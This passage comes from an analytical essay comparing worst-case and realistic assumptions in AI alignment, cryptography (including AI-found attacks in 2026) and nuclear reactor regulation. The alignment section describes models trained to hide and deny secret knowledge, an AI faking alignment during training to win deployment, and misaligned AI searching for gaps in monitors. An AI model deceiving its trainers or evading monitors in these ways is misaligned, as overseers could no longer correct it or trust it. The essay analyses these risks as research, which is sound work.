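Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk by only a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He argues that this is an unusually large reduction for a small organisation's effort. In reply to a critic, he said that one of the main arguments against working on such a project is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and AI might take over anyway because developers apply them badly.

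Other researchers have looked for hidden knowledge in existing models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that signals inside a model can show whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes similar results with "quirky" models, where simple measurements of internal activity recovered correct answers although the models' outputs were wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to act on a secret while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The techniques that best helped an auditor guess the secrets didn't require access to the model's internals.

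These experiments suggest that knowledge a model doesn't disclose can often be extracted, at least in today's models. They don't meet the 2021 standard. Cywiński and colleagues could check the auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets themselves, and nobody can check a superhuman AI's knowledge of physics that way. A breaker could also accept every result and still describe a future model that defeats all the techniques. A developer who has to release a model this year will learn more from the techniques' success rates than from that hypothetical model.

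### Security mindset

Yudkowsky's fullest defence of assuming the worst is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), the first of his two dialogues. His security expert considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. The expert adds that the "adversary" part matters less than the "optimization part", because any force that systematically selects for strange behaviour can find it, and that a program with no bad inputs is safe however clever the attacker is.

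Her main advice concerns the assumptions a system depends on. She uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys would be little better, because an attacker who finds two can probably read the whole disk. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that can confirm a correct password but can't feasibly be turned back into one. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

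Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that improves itself. He would have it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. The programmers then don't have to guess whether the improvement will take a millisecond or a year. This solution needs few assumptions, and it is worth having even if rapid improvement is very unlikely. Unlike Billy Brown's 1998 list of escape routes, it doesn't require anyone to think of every way that things could go wrong.

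Assuming the worst is harder to justify when removing an assumption takes a lot of time or means giving up features. Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from Schneier, but Schneier objects that worst-case thinking considers only half of the cost-benefit equation. The expert in the second MIRI dialogue expects a secure version of a novel product to take at least two more years or 50 per cent more time, whichever is less. She also says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu can. For software that can't destroy anything important, she thinks it is sensible to fix bugs as they appear. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't want everyone to assume the worst. Where the stakes are high, though, he accepts the extra time and lost features as unavoidable, while Schneier would still ask whether the protection is worth them.

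### Whether training has an adversary

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that security is the wrong model for training an AI to have good values, because usually no adversary is looking for flaws in the training method. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, since attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a training technique, so Pope considered a technique that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time very close to a full solution.

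He also pointed out that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. Swapping neighbouring layers of a model does little damage, and doubling its size usually works fine, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. He accepted that users attack AI models and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argued that an AI nobody has built yet can't sabotage the training that might produce it.

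Shlegeris had made much the same point about gradient descent two years earlier, and Pope is right about this. Before a misaligned model exists, the risk depends on how often training produces one. A training technique that yields good values 99 per cent of the time could therefore be excellent, while a monitor that catches 99 per cent of a misaligned AI's possible plans could be nearly useless, because the AI will look for the other 1 per cent. But whether a 99 per cent success rate in training is nearly a full solution depends on the stakes and on how often developers use the technique. If they trained 100 models with it and the failures were independent, at least one would probably be misaligned.

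Yudkowsky's remark about optimisation also complicates Pope's argument, because developers select among models without meaning any harm. Suppose training could produce any of 1,000 models with equal probability. Of these, 900 are obviously misaligned, 90 are aligned, and 10 are misaligned but look aligned in every test. A developer who keeps training until a model passes the tests will end up with one of the other 100. Testing this way raises the chance of an aligned model from 9 to 90 per cent, but it also raises the chance of a hidden misaligned one from 1 to 10 per cent, and repeating the tests won't reduce that chance. An adversary would always pick one of the 10, whereas the developer is equally likely to get any of the 100, so the result depends on how common each kind is.

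A critic replied to Pope that the adversary is the AI that training creates, and that aligned AI is a narrow target that most ways of training will miss. How narrow the target is depends again on proportions, which intuitions from computer security can't settle. The point about the adversary is stronger than Pope allowed, because a model can act on its goals during training. If it understands that it is in training and wants to keep those goals, it can behave well until training ends.

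Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that an AI could become an adversary before its training is over. He says that AI systems are already fully aware when developers are evaluating them. An AI that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned, and further training would then reward its goals instead of correcting them. In that case, a 99 per cent success rate on earlier models would be weak evidence about the next one. Christiano thinks this is possible but doesn't claim it will happen. Researchers can look for it by testing models at intervals during training, but the tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

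## How cryptographers choose what to assume about an attacker

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, as Shlegeris pointed out. They don't assume the worst about everything, however. They grant attackers some powers without asking whether any real attacker has them, but they cap one power, computation, at a stated number. In 2026, AI systems showed that some of those numbers were wrong.

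### Powers that attackers get for free

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, listed six requirements for a military cipher. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns its method. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users must be able to change it whenever they like. The principle makes sense even if the enemy might never learn the method, because a key is easier to replace. An army can issue a new key the same day, but if it loses a secret method, it has to invent another and retrain everyone who uses it. Publishing the method also lets friendly experts look for flaws before anyone depends on it.

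In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao assumed that the attacker controls the network. A Dolev-Yao attacker can read, block and alter every message, and can also join in as an ordinary user. Rescorla and Korver's threat model for the internet gives the attacker similar powers. But Dolev and Yao also assumed that the encryption itself is perfect, so nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the key.

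An attacker who can intercept and alter messages can learn secrets even without breaking the encryption. Suppose anyone can lock a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can unlock it. Alice locks a secret with Bob's key, writes her name on the outside and sends it. To confirm that it arrived, Bob's computer sends the secret back, locked with the key of whoever's name is on the outside. Mallory intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and passes it on. Bob's computer then returns the secret locked with Mallory's key, so Mallory can read it. Locking Alice's name inside the message with the secret prevents this, because Mallory can no longer change the name.

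Under Dolev and Yao's rules, this is a flaw no matter how rarely criminals intercept messages, and a designer can find it with pencil and paper. A designer who thought that interception was rare might have let it through.

### A limit on computation

Kerckhoffs required a cipher to be unbreakable in practice, but not necessarily in mathematical theory. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that the stronger standard, perfect secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computation, requires a random key at least as long as all the messages it protects. A company that wanted to send a terabyte of data this way would first have to deliver a terabyte of key by some other safe route.

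Cryptographers almost always settle for computational security instead, which means that an attacker who does no more than a stated amount of computation has only a negligible chance of success. A common figure is 2^128 operations, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker has a billion machines that each try a trillion keys a second. Trying all 2^128 keys would take nearly 11 billion years, and finding the right one would take half as long on average. An attacker who stopped after 2^64 tries would have a chance of one in 2^64, or about one in 18 quintillion. Unlike the one-in-a-million estimate for an AI's deception, this ratio is a probability, because the user picks the key at random and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one.

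The 2^128 figure is the number of operations the best known attack needs, and that attack isn't always trying every key. Elliptic curves are mathematical structures that let two strangers agree on a key over an open line. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 operations, far fewer than the roughly 2^256 needed to try every key, so cryptographers say the curve has 128 bits of security. If someone finds a better attack, the same curve will have fewer bits of security.

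### Why this pessimism is cheap

Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key but adds very little work for the user. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, scrambles data in repeated rounds, using 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Moving to the longer key therefore increases the user's work by 40 per cent and multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^128. An ordinary laptop can encrypt more than a billion bytes a second, so few users notice the difference.

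Pessimism about the network also has little downside, but for a different reason. A strong attacker can do everything a weak one can, so a scheme that survives the strong attacker survives the weak one too. In cryptography this follows logically as long as the weak attacker's powers are a subset of the strong one's, whereas Yudkowsky's version of the argument, about AI goals, could fail. A design that withstands the strong attacker can serve both a bank and a teenager's diary, and nobody has to estimate who might be eavesdropping on either.

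Cryptographers often assume an attacker with far more access than any real one could get. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES under the usual assumption for such work, that attackers can have any text they choose encrypted and see the result. Earlier attacks of this kind needed 2^105 chosen texts. A victim encrypting a billion texts a second would take more than a quadrillion years to supply them. Researchers study such attacks anyway to measure how close anyone has come to breaking the full cipher.

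Planning for the worst case suits AI confinement less well than encryption, because each restriction makes the AI less useful, while a user of AES loses almost nothing by choosing the stronger version.

### The numbers that moved in 2026

Cryptographers have evidence for the cap but no proof. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many systems that let strangers exchange secrets, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. RSA, which dates from 1978, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians have studied that problem for about 350 years, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026).

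A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore held a public competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning replacements that should resist quantum computers, and issued the first standards in 2024. It continued to look for more digital signature schemes, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software.

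One candidate was HAWK, designed by a team that included researchers at Leiden University. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited, and Anthropic reports that it effectively halves the key strength. Because strength is an exponent, halving it removes far more than half of the attacker's work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of operations needed fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Each step of the real attack takes longer than that, but the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics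 new results* (2026) that it runs in a few hours, so anyone can check it.

The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength, but it would also remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No deployed system used HAWK, so the competition worked as intended, but two years of expert review turned out to be weaker evidence of security than it had seemed.

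The model itself was also overconfident in the work on AES. In early runs it reported finding nothing because there was "nothing easy to find", and it had to be pushed to look for new ideas. It then made the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

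The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October barely affected practical 3-SAT problems, but researchers soon used it to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns, which make the keys smaller but give attackers more to exploit. NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both use structured lattices.

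On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a new attack for quantum computers and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. The simplest formula of that kind gives n^(log₂ n) steps to break a problem of size n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the number of steps only from 2^64 to 2^81. Under an exponential formula such as 2^n, the number would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

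Those figures illustrate the growth, but attacking the actual standards would take far more computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. Older methods need far fewer operations, and even those were already far out of reach. The new attack does best as n grows, but the standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks of that size.

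CIRG nevertheless thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and says a key question is whether these will reduce the computation needed to break systems in use. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections urgently, because AI is giving them increasingly capable tools for analysis. These positions are compatible because an attack that needs more than 2^1000 operations is no danger today, but it shows that the algebraic structure helps attackers in a way nobody had established before.

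On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before announcing this, and they are withholding their methods. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but are now doing so by the first half of 2027.

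Neither company named the algorithms, so outside experts have had to guess from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. It lists unapproved algorithms that operators of sensitive government systems should look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes the popular 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or a larger curve, P-384. He concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The list would therefore look much the same with or without a new attack, which makes it poor evidence of one. A better clue, also from Valsorda, is that the NSA now accepts a widely available combination of old and new key exchange that it used to advise against. This suggests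 that the NSA is in a hurry, but it doesn't identify the weak algorithm.

### Mosca's rule

How urgently people should switch to new cryptography depends on what they are protecting. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, proposed a test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until someone has a working attack. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything.

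An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. NSA (2026) states that adversaries are already doing this. In the table, migration takes five years.

| Data | Must stay secret for | x + y | Attack 20 years away | Attack 12 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 2 years | 7 | 13 years to spare | 5 years to spare |
| Business plans | 10 years | 15 | 5 years to spare | 3 years late |
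| State secrets | 75 years | 80 | 60 years late | 68 years late |

If an attack is 12 years away, business plans sent today are safe because they need protection only until year 10. Plans sent in year 4, still under the old system, need protection until year 14, so they are exposed for two years. The company exposes whatever it sends between year 2 and year 5, which it could avoid by finishing the migration in two years instead of five.

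The state secrets are in a worse position. If the attack arrives in year 20, a 75-year secret sent today under the old system will be exposed for 55 years, even if the migration finishes tomorrow. Faster migration only reduces how many more secrets the adversary archives. The 75-year figure comes from SMBlog, where Bellovin says the NSA has secrets it wants to keep that long or longer, but he doesn't much mind who reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years. He warns readers that the agency's threat model is probably not theirs.

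Five years for migration may be optimistic. In 2008 the US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, a system for checking that internet address records are genuine. The agencies had guidance and a pilot project to practise on. Hurst points out that NIST can still find federal domains without DNSSEC nearly 17 years after the deadline. A few late systems don't expose the rest, but a planner whose most sensitive system is among the late ones should set y to the time that system will take, not the average.

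The calculation is different for signatures, which are not at risk until attackers can forge them. This makes x effectively zero, so the migration only has to finish before attackers can do this. But migration can be slow because some devices check their software updates with an algorithm built into the hardware. A device bought today may still be running in 20 years, and if nobody can change its algorithm, y is 20 unless the owner replaces the device sooner.

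Nobody knows z, but the rule doesn't require an exact value. Like Sunstein's breakeven analysis, it replaces an open-ended forecast with a narrower question. The company with the business plans only needs to decide whether an attack might plausibly arrive within 15 years. If serious estimates run from 20 to 40 years, it can migrate at its own pace. If they run from 10 to 40, the conservative choice is to plan for 10.

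That approach still depends on someone thinking of the right kind of attack. Planners had mostly defined z as the time until a large quantum computer exists. Valsorda infers that the unpublished attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentions no great advance in quantum hardware. If he is right, even the lowest quantum estimate was too high for the affected systems, because a mathematical advance made the attack possible without a quantum computer.

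### Which precautions paid off

Safety margins worked well for LEA, a cipher for small devices that uses 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed about 2^98 pairs of texts, too many to be practical. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview reduced this to below 2^30 texts, and that the new attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. A designer who had stopped at 13 rounds because the best known attack was impractical would now have a broken cipher, but the full version has 11 more rounds. In AES, the three rounds beyond the best attack add about 43 per cent to the work of the first seven, which makes little difference on modern processors. Margins are harder to add to HAWK, because doubling its keys removed its selling points.

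A hybrid combines an old scheme with a new one to protect against a mistake about either. The two sides agree on one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix them, so an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be 0.25 per cent. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a post-quantum scheme called SIKE on real browser connections, always together with an elliptic curve. Three years later researchers broke SIKE in an hour on a laptop, but anyone who had recorded the test traffic would still have had to break the elliptic curve to read it.

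The curve adds only 32 bytes to the roughly 1,100 that each side sends for ML-KEM. The larger drawback of a hybrid is complexity, since it has more parts to build and check. Valsorda thinks the NSA formerly opposed hybrids because it preferred simplicity.

A hybrid's weak point is the assumption that its two methods will fail independently. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the middle of a transition to new codes was the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, unless AI undermines all the hard problems together. He also allowed that shared-key ciphers such as AES might survive while every method of exchanging secrets between strangers fails. A hybrid of two such methods would not help in that case. A narrower advance could still threaten both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which belong to one mathematical family, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan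 Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the alternative to ML-KEM from outside that family is unfinished. CIRG wants standards bodies to prioritise more diverse designs even if they are less efficient. It also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them, which would give cryptographers better evidence for their numbers than a list of successful attacks.

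Early migration has a mixed record. Organisations that had already moved their connections to an ML-KEM hybrid have little to fear for that traffic, even if Valsorda is right about the curves. Those that waited must now rush through several years' work. NSA warns that organisations that buy equipment without the new protections could have to replace expensive hardware later. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls panic an expensive way to make major upgrades and blames the panic on a lack of solid information. Organisations can't choose a sensible z for Mosca's rule without knowing which algorithms are weak or what resources an attack requires.

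But a planner who leaves an old scheme early out of caution is still taking a chance on the new one. The NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, and ten years later it told those who hadn't yet switched not to spend much on doing so, because post-quantum replacements were coming. If the 256-bit curves are the weak algorithms, some organisations that followed the first advice moved to a system that failed sooner than the one they left. Their decision was reasonable, because curves were more efficient and looked at least as secure.

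The NSA and CIRG therefore both recommend agility, which means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. Devices must be built with spare memory and processing power for algorithms that don't exist yet. Agility is the only precaution here that doesn't depend on guessing which scheme will fail. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors, before choosing a device, how to change the algorithm that checks its software. If that would require replacing the circuit board, they can still choose another product.

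Britain's cybersecurity agency responded to the NSA's advisory by repeating its existing timetable, under which organisations with valuable data or critical systems should finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031. The agency still recommends a measured approach for most other users.

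## How nuclear regulators moved from prescribed pessimism to best estimates

Users barely notice a longer encryption key, so cryptographers can safely make pessimistic assumptions. Nuclear regulators have to be more careful, because pessimistic assumptions can limit how much electricity a reactor generates and make some accidents more likely. In 1974, US regulators prescribed pessimistic assumptions for calculating whether a reactor would survive a burst pipe, but in 1988 they let companies use realistic ones instead.

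### The accident a plant must survive

A design-basis accident is one that designers must show their plant can survive without exceeding stated limits. The 1974 rules deal with the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water cooling the reactor core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing "decay heat", at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps have to get water back into the core before the fuel overheats.

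Thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, hold the fuel. At high temperatures zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. The US federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C, and allows the reaction to consume no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. These limits date from January 1974 and were still in force in July 2026.

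Engineers have to calculate the temperature for a range of pipe breaks, up to the largest pipe snapping so that water pours from both ends. They don't have to assume that the steel vessel around the core bursts. The worst case is therefore limited, and regulators set the limits partly by judging which failures were too unlikely to plan for.

Until 1988 the calculation also had to follow Appendix K to the regulations, which by the NRC's count describes about 40 required or acceptable features. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over US reactor regulation in 1975.) The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* includes these:

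| Part of the calculation | What engineers must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | 2 per cent above the licensed level, unless the company shows that its instruments are more accurate |
| Decay heat | 20 per cent above a proposed 1971 industry standard, for a reactor that has been running for ever |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |
| Emergency water injected while escaping steam could sweep it away | All of it is lost |
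| Coolant pumps during refilling | Jammed, if that makes the fuel hotter; otherwise spinning freely |

Suppose a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat actually gives off 2 per cent of that, or 60 megawatts, some time after the break. The first two assumptions raise the figure to 3,000 × 1.02 × 0.02 × 1.2, or about 73 megawatts, before the engineer assumes anything about pumps or pipes.

This was a reasonable way to regulate in 1974. In small-scale tests in Idaho a few years earlier, steam had swept emergency water away before it could reach the simulated core, and nobody knew how a full-sized reactor would behave. D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, attributes the early conservative methods mostly to the difficulty of modelling complicated physics with limited computers and too little data. Engineers who can't estimate the error in a calculation can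 still set each input towards the dangerous end of its range.

### Small breaks and Three Mile Island

Many people in the nuclear industry reasoned that a plant able to survive the largest break could survive any smaller one, just as a cryptographic scheme that withstands a strong attacker also withstands a weak one. The emergency pumps could supply enough water for a small leak, but a small break unfolds differently from a large one. It can last for hours at high pressure, and it gives operators time to help or to make things worse.

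In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government, estimated that a large pipe break would occur about once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the smallest breaks it considered about once in 1,000 years. It concluded that small breaks and other minor upsets contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large break that dominated the regulations. Reviewers later found that the study had understated its uncertainties, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

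Two months later, on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Water escaped through the valve as it would through a small break, and the emergency pumps started automatically.

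The operators then cut back the emergency water. A gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. They didn't realise that the core was losing water even though the pressuriser level was high. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Keeping the tank from filling is conservative when the reactor has too much water, but dangerous when the reactor has a leak. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made this mistake in 1977, at low power and without damaging the core. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had pressed for clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island.

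The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the industry's preoccupation with large breaks and concluded that the emergency system would have prevented serious damage if the operators had left it running. Although Appendix K didn't cause the stuck valve or the misleading light, it directed a great deal of analysis towards large breaks, in which machines do nearly everything within minutes. Operators learned little from that analysis about recognising a slow leak.

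The NRC's plan after the accident called for more realistic models of small breaks. The agency's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) later explained that uncertainty in these calculations matters much less than whether operators recognise the accident and use the right equipment. Realistic calculations help operators because they need to know what their gauges will show. An exaggerated temperature may be useful for sizing a pump, but it can mislead operators trying to work out what is happening.

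### How pessimistic inputs pile up

The UK nuclear industry's guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (Safety Directors Forum, 2015) is for people who write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It warns that combining several pessimistic inputs can easily give a "ridiculously unrealistic" result without the analyst noticing.

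Suppose the radiation dose from a leak is proportional to each of three uncertain quantities, such as the amount of material present, the fraction released and the fraction that gets past the filters. If an analyst makes each ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. But the three are unlikely to all be that bad at once. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being at least ten times its best estimate, and they vary independently along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the dose has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 10^√3, or about 54, times the best estimate. An analyst who wanted a figure with a 5 per cent chance of being too low would therefore have calculated a dose nearly 19 times too high.

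Overestimating the dose from a possible accident can cause harm. The Safety Directors Forum describes safety cases that require extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation year after year to guard against an accident that analysts have exaggerated. Other safety cases are so complicated that they delay the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place longer. If analysts exaggerate some risks but not others, managers also can't tell which risks are largest.

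The pessimistic cooling calculations that Appendix K required for a burst pipe made it harder to protect the reactor vessel from cracking. Neutrons gradually make the vessel's steel brittle, and a brittle vessel may crack if cold water suddenly chills it. The emergency cooling system might be unable to cope with a cracked vessel. Fuel designers can protect the steel by producing less power near the edge of the core and more in the middle, but the calculations limited how much power any one part of the core could produce. The NRC expected realistic calculations to give designers more freedom to protect the vessel.

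Hidden margins can also conceal mistakes. Researchers found that one approved formula sometimes overestimated how well steam and water would cool the fuel, making the fuel seem cooler than it would be. The NRC still let companies use the formula in models it had already approved, because their other, pessimistic assumptions more than made up for the error. A company lost this permission if it changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. Otherwise, it could have removed the pessimism and kept the error. The NRC could tell that the models were still pessimistic overall only because it had realistic calculations to compare them with.

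Some pessimism is harmless. The British guide recommends treating a set of sealed radioactive sources as if each were as strong as the strongest, provided this doesn't lead to burdensome precautions for the weaker ones. This assumption saves work, and everyone can see that it overstates the strength of the weaker sources.

### The rule of 1988

By 1988, research had shown that cladding would stay much cooler in a loss-of-coolant accident than Appendix K calculations indicated. The NRC's new rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), let a company calculate the temperature realistically if it compared its model with experiments, estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Engineers call this method best estimate plus uncertainty. Companies could also keep using Appendix K, as most commenters on the question had asked.

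One commenter objected that the change was meant solely to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that Appendix K had "served the public well in 1974", when uncertainty was great, but that keeping an unnecessary margin could divert resources from where they would do more for safety. The commenter was right that money was at stake, since the NRC expected some plants to raise their power by about 5 per cent, which it valued at between $18 million and $127 million per plant.

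A plant that does this operates closer to the 2,200°F limit and can release slightly more radioactive material if its core melts. The NRC judged the added risk negligible, but admitted that some plants might reduce their emergency equipment. It argued mainly that large breaks are so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. This is a good argument for relaxing the rule, but it also suggests that much of the work on Appendix K had done little to improve safety.

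Regulators relaxed the assumptions they could check against experiments but kept most of the pessimism about what might go wrong. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) version of best estimate plus uncertainty, engineers model the physics realistically but still make conservative assumptions about which equipment will work. Under the 1989 US guide, engineers likewise still assume the largest pipe break and a single equipment failure.

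Regulators later applied the same principle to the requirement that companies assume a reactor is running at 2 per cent above its licensed power. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let companies assume a smaller margin if they could justify it. For example, a plant that can show its power measurements are accurate to within 0.5 per cent can use 1.005 times its licensed power instead of 1.02.

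New evidence doesn't always justify relaxing a rule. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed revising the cladding limits after researchers found new ways the metal could become brittle. A plant that has already used some of its margin to generate more power has less left when such a discovery is made.

### What 95 per cent at 95 per cent means

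The 1989 guide accepts a 95 per cent probability of staying within the limits. Many engineers also require 95 per cent confidence in that result. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) applies both requirements to the cladding temperature, which must stay at or below 1,200°C with at least 95 per cent probability, at a statistical confidence of at least 95 per cent.

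The probability accounts for uncertainty about the accident, including decay heat, pump performance and many other inputs. These give the calculation a range of possible results, and at least 95 per cent of that range must be within the limit. The confidence accounts for the risk of a misleading sample, because engineers can't run the computer model for every combination of inputs. They pick combinations at random and might pick mild ones.

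A common method is to run the model N times and use the highest temperature. Let T be the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of coming out below T, so the chance that all N do is 0.95^N, and in that case even the highest result is too low. That chance is 60 per cent with 10 runs, 5.1 per cent with 58 and 4.8 per cent with 59, so 59 runs are enough for 95 per cent confidence. If the highest of the 59 is 2,100°F, the plant passes.

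This method usually overestimates the 95 per cent point. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a bell curve whose true 95 per cent point is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 runs averaged 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, while the fourth-highest of 153 runs, which gives the same confidence, averaged 1.989.

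Suppose the average temperature is 1,750°F and the standard deviation is 200°F. The true 95 per cent point is then 2,079°F, which is within the limit. The 59-run method would give 2,213°F on average, and the 153-run method 2,148°F. A safe plant would therefore often fail the test with 59 runs and usually pass with 153. The extra pessimism comes from the engineers' limited information, and they can reduce it by running the model more often. Under Appendix K, they had to include the extra 20 per cent of decay heat however many times they ran the model.

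The 95 per cent is the probability that a reactor stays within the temperature limit if a large pipe breaks, so it doesn't imply a 5 per cent chance of a meltdown. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one large break in 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, a plant that only just passed would exceed the limit in such an accident about once in 200,000 years. The NRC chose 95 per cent mainly because engineers already used it for similar problems, and did not derive it from the harm a failure would do.

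The test covers only the uncertainties that engineers put into the model, so running it more times won't reveal a type of accident they left out.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan opened in 1971. Its designers planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chile earthquake. The owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The four reactor buildings that flooded worst stood 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011, after a magnitude 9 earthquake, the water around them rose to about 14 to 15 metres above sea level. It disabled nearly all the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

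TEPCO's 2002 method was already pessimistic in part, so its failure does not show that the company should have assumed the worst instead of making a realistic estimate. Engineers varied the position and angle of each earthquake they considered and used the version that produced the highest wave. But they left out a large enough earthquake in the right place, and adding 20 per cent to 6.1 metres would still have given only 7.3 metres.

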